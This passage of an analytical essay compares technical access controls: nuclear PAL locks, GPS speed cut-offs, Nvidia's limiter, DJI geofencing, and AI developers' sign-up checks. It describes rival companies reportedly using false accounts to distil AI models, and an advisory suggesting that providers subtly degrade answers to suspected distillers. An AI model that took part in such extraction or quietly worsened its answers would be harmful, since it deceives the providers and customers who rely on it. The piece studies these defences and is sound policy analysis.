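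These replies defend distillation in general but don't address the false accounts. In another statement, translated by CSET, the commerce ministry argues that the accusations lack evidence and don't account for how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. The timing argument is weaker if MiniMax could redirect its collection within a day, though training a model on the results still takes time.

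The complaint about evidence has more merit. Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence, in some cases to particular researchers, but it has not published the underlying records and has a commercial interest in the matter. The American advisory wrongly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither had been released by then. Some details are therefore unreliable, but the general finding is more credible because two competing developers reported it separately and the replies did not deny that the accounts existed.

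Closing this gate would help developers stop rivals from copying their models, but it would also lose them revenue, because every extra check at sign-up turns away some honest customers. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes most often used to create false accounts.

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This could work well against a company that wants millions of good answers, but it would be unfair to a wrongly suspected customer, who could complain about a refusal but may never find out that the answers were made slightly worse.

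### What the two lasting gates have in common

The PALs and the GPS cut-offs held, while the other three gates gave way at least in part. Physical possession explains only some of this difference, because it matters mainly when the gate's weak point is in the device. It fits Nvidia's limiter, which owners could work on at home for as long as they needed. But buyers also have their GPS receivers at home, and those cut-offs held. AI developers keep their models on their own servers, but guarding a data centre doesn't stop people from using false accounts to exploit a weakness in the sign-up process.

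The cases differ in how many people can try to get past the gate and what happens to them if they fail. A miner could test one program after another on a graphics card that cost a few hundred dollars. Someone attacking a PAL would first have to steal a weapon from armed guards, and might then disable it with a few wrong guesses. The size of the reward doesn't explain the difference well, because a working nuclear weapon would be worth far more to a thief than a faster graphics card.

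Legal backing best matches which gates held. A presidential order required the PALs, and export law requires the GPS cut-offs. No law required Nvidia's limiter or DJI's geofencing, and AI companies have relied mostly on their terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company in China. The GPS rule is also easy to enforce, because it applies to a limited number of manufacturers whose products anyone can buy and test. Law isn't enough by itself, as the smuggling of AI chips shows.

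The key holder's interest matters about as much, and legal backing works partly by changing it. A receiver manufacturer might like to sell to any rocket builder, but not at the risk of prosecution. DJI had no such reason to put up with its customers' complaints. The Minuteman panel is the best comparison because the missiles and the organization in charge of them stayed the same. The lock did little while Strategic Air Command saw it as an obstacle, but the command made the lock work once it had something to gain.

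Substitutes affected how much each gate achieved more than whether it lasted. A cryptocurrency miner could use older graphics cards or another manufacturer's, and a pilot could buy a drone from a company without geofencing. States can build their own GPS receivers without the speed cut-offs, yet the cut-offs have survived, probably because few ordinary customers want a receiver that works at 2,000 km/h. By contrast, almost everyone who might have bought the Clipper chip preferred something else.

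The gates also needed very different amounts of maintenance. A speed threshold in a GPS receiver needs almost none. DJI had to keep its maps current and employ people to review unlocking requests. Nvidia had to include the limit in every driver it released, and within weeks it released one without it. AI developers have to look constantly for new false accounts. The PALs needed plenty of maintenance too, but the US military had the money and staff to provide it.

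Five cases can't establish a rule, especially when they were chosen from famous ones, which leaves out gates that failed quietly or worked so well that nobody wrote about them. With six conditions to compare, one could also fit by luck. If a coin toss decided whether each condition was present in each case, there would be about a 17% chance that at least one condition matched all five outcomes. Anyone judging whether a key holder "wanted" the gate closed already knows whether the gate held, which could bias the judgment. The two lasting gates are also both Cold War military controls, so something else about that setting might explain their success.

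### Early gates and retrofits

In these cases, building a gate early or late did not alone determine whether it succeeded. The PALs were retrofitted to American nuclear weapons that had been in Europe for years before Kennedy's order. The retrofit succeeded because the government owned every weapon, knew where each one was and could send technicians to it, but it still took 14 years. A chip manufacturer adding a gate to chips it had already sold would have none of those advantages.

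Nvidia put the limiter only on new cards, and miners kept using their old ones at full speed. Ethereum mining was already an established business by then, with specialist companies that had the skills and income to attack the limiter.

The GPS cut-offs came before cheap receivers reached a mass market, which may be the main reason so few people have objected to them. No airline or phone company depended on navigating at missile speeds, so the limits took nothing away from them. The cut-offs were also based on speed, which has a stable connection with the original danger because a ballistic missile has to fly fast, whoever builds it and whatever technology they use. It is hard to think of a property of dangerous AI models that is as easy to measure and as unlikely to change.

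DJI also built its gate early, and the gate probably did the most good in its first years, when little else kept inexperienced pilots away from airports. Governments then wrote their own rules, which set different boundaries and assigned responsibility differently. An early gate may need to be replaced when that happens, and DJI replaced its gate with a weaker one.

The Minuteman panel had a place for a code from early on, but the military apparently left it open for 15 years. When the military wanted a working lock in 1977, it still had to install new panels.

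AI companies had accounts and usage limits from the start, so they could always shut out a customer they had identified as a problem. But they let most people sign up without proving who they were, and hundreds of millions of users are now accustomed to that. Stronger identity checks are a retrofit, and Anthropic began introducing them for consumer accounts only in the summer of 2026.
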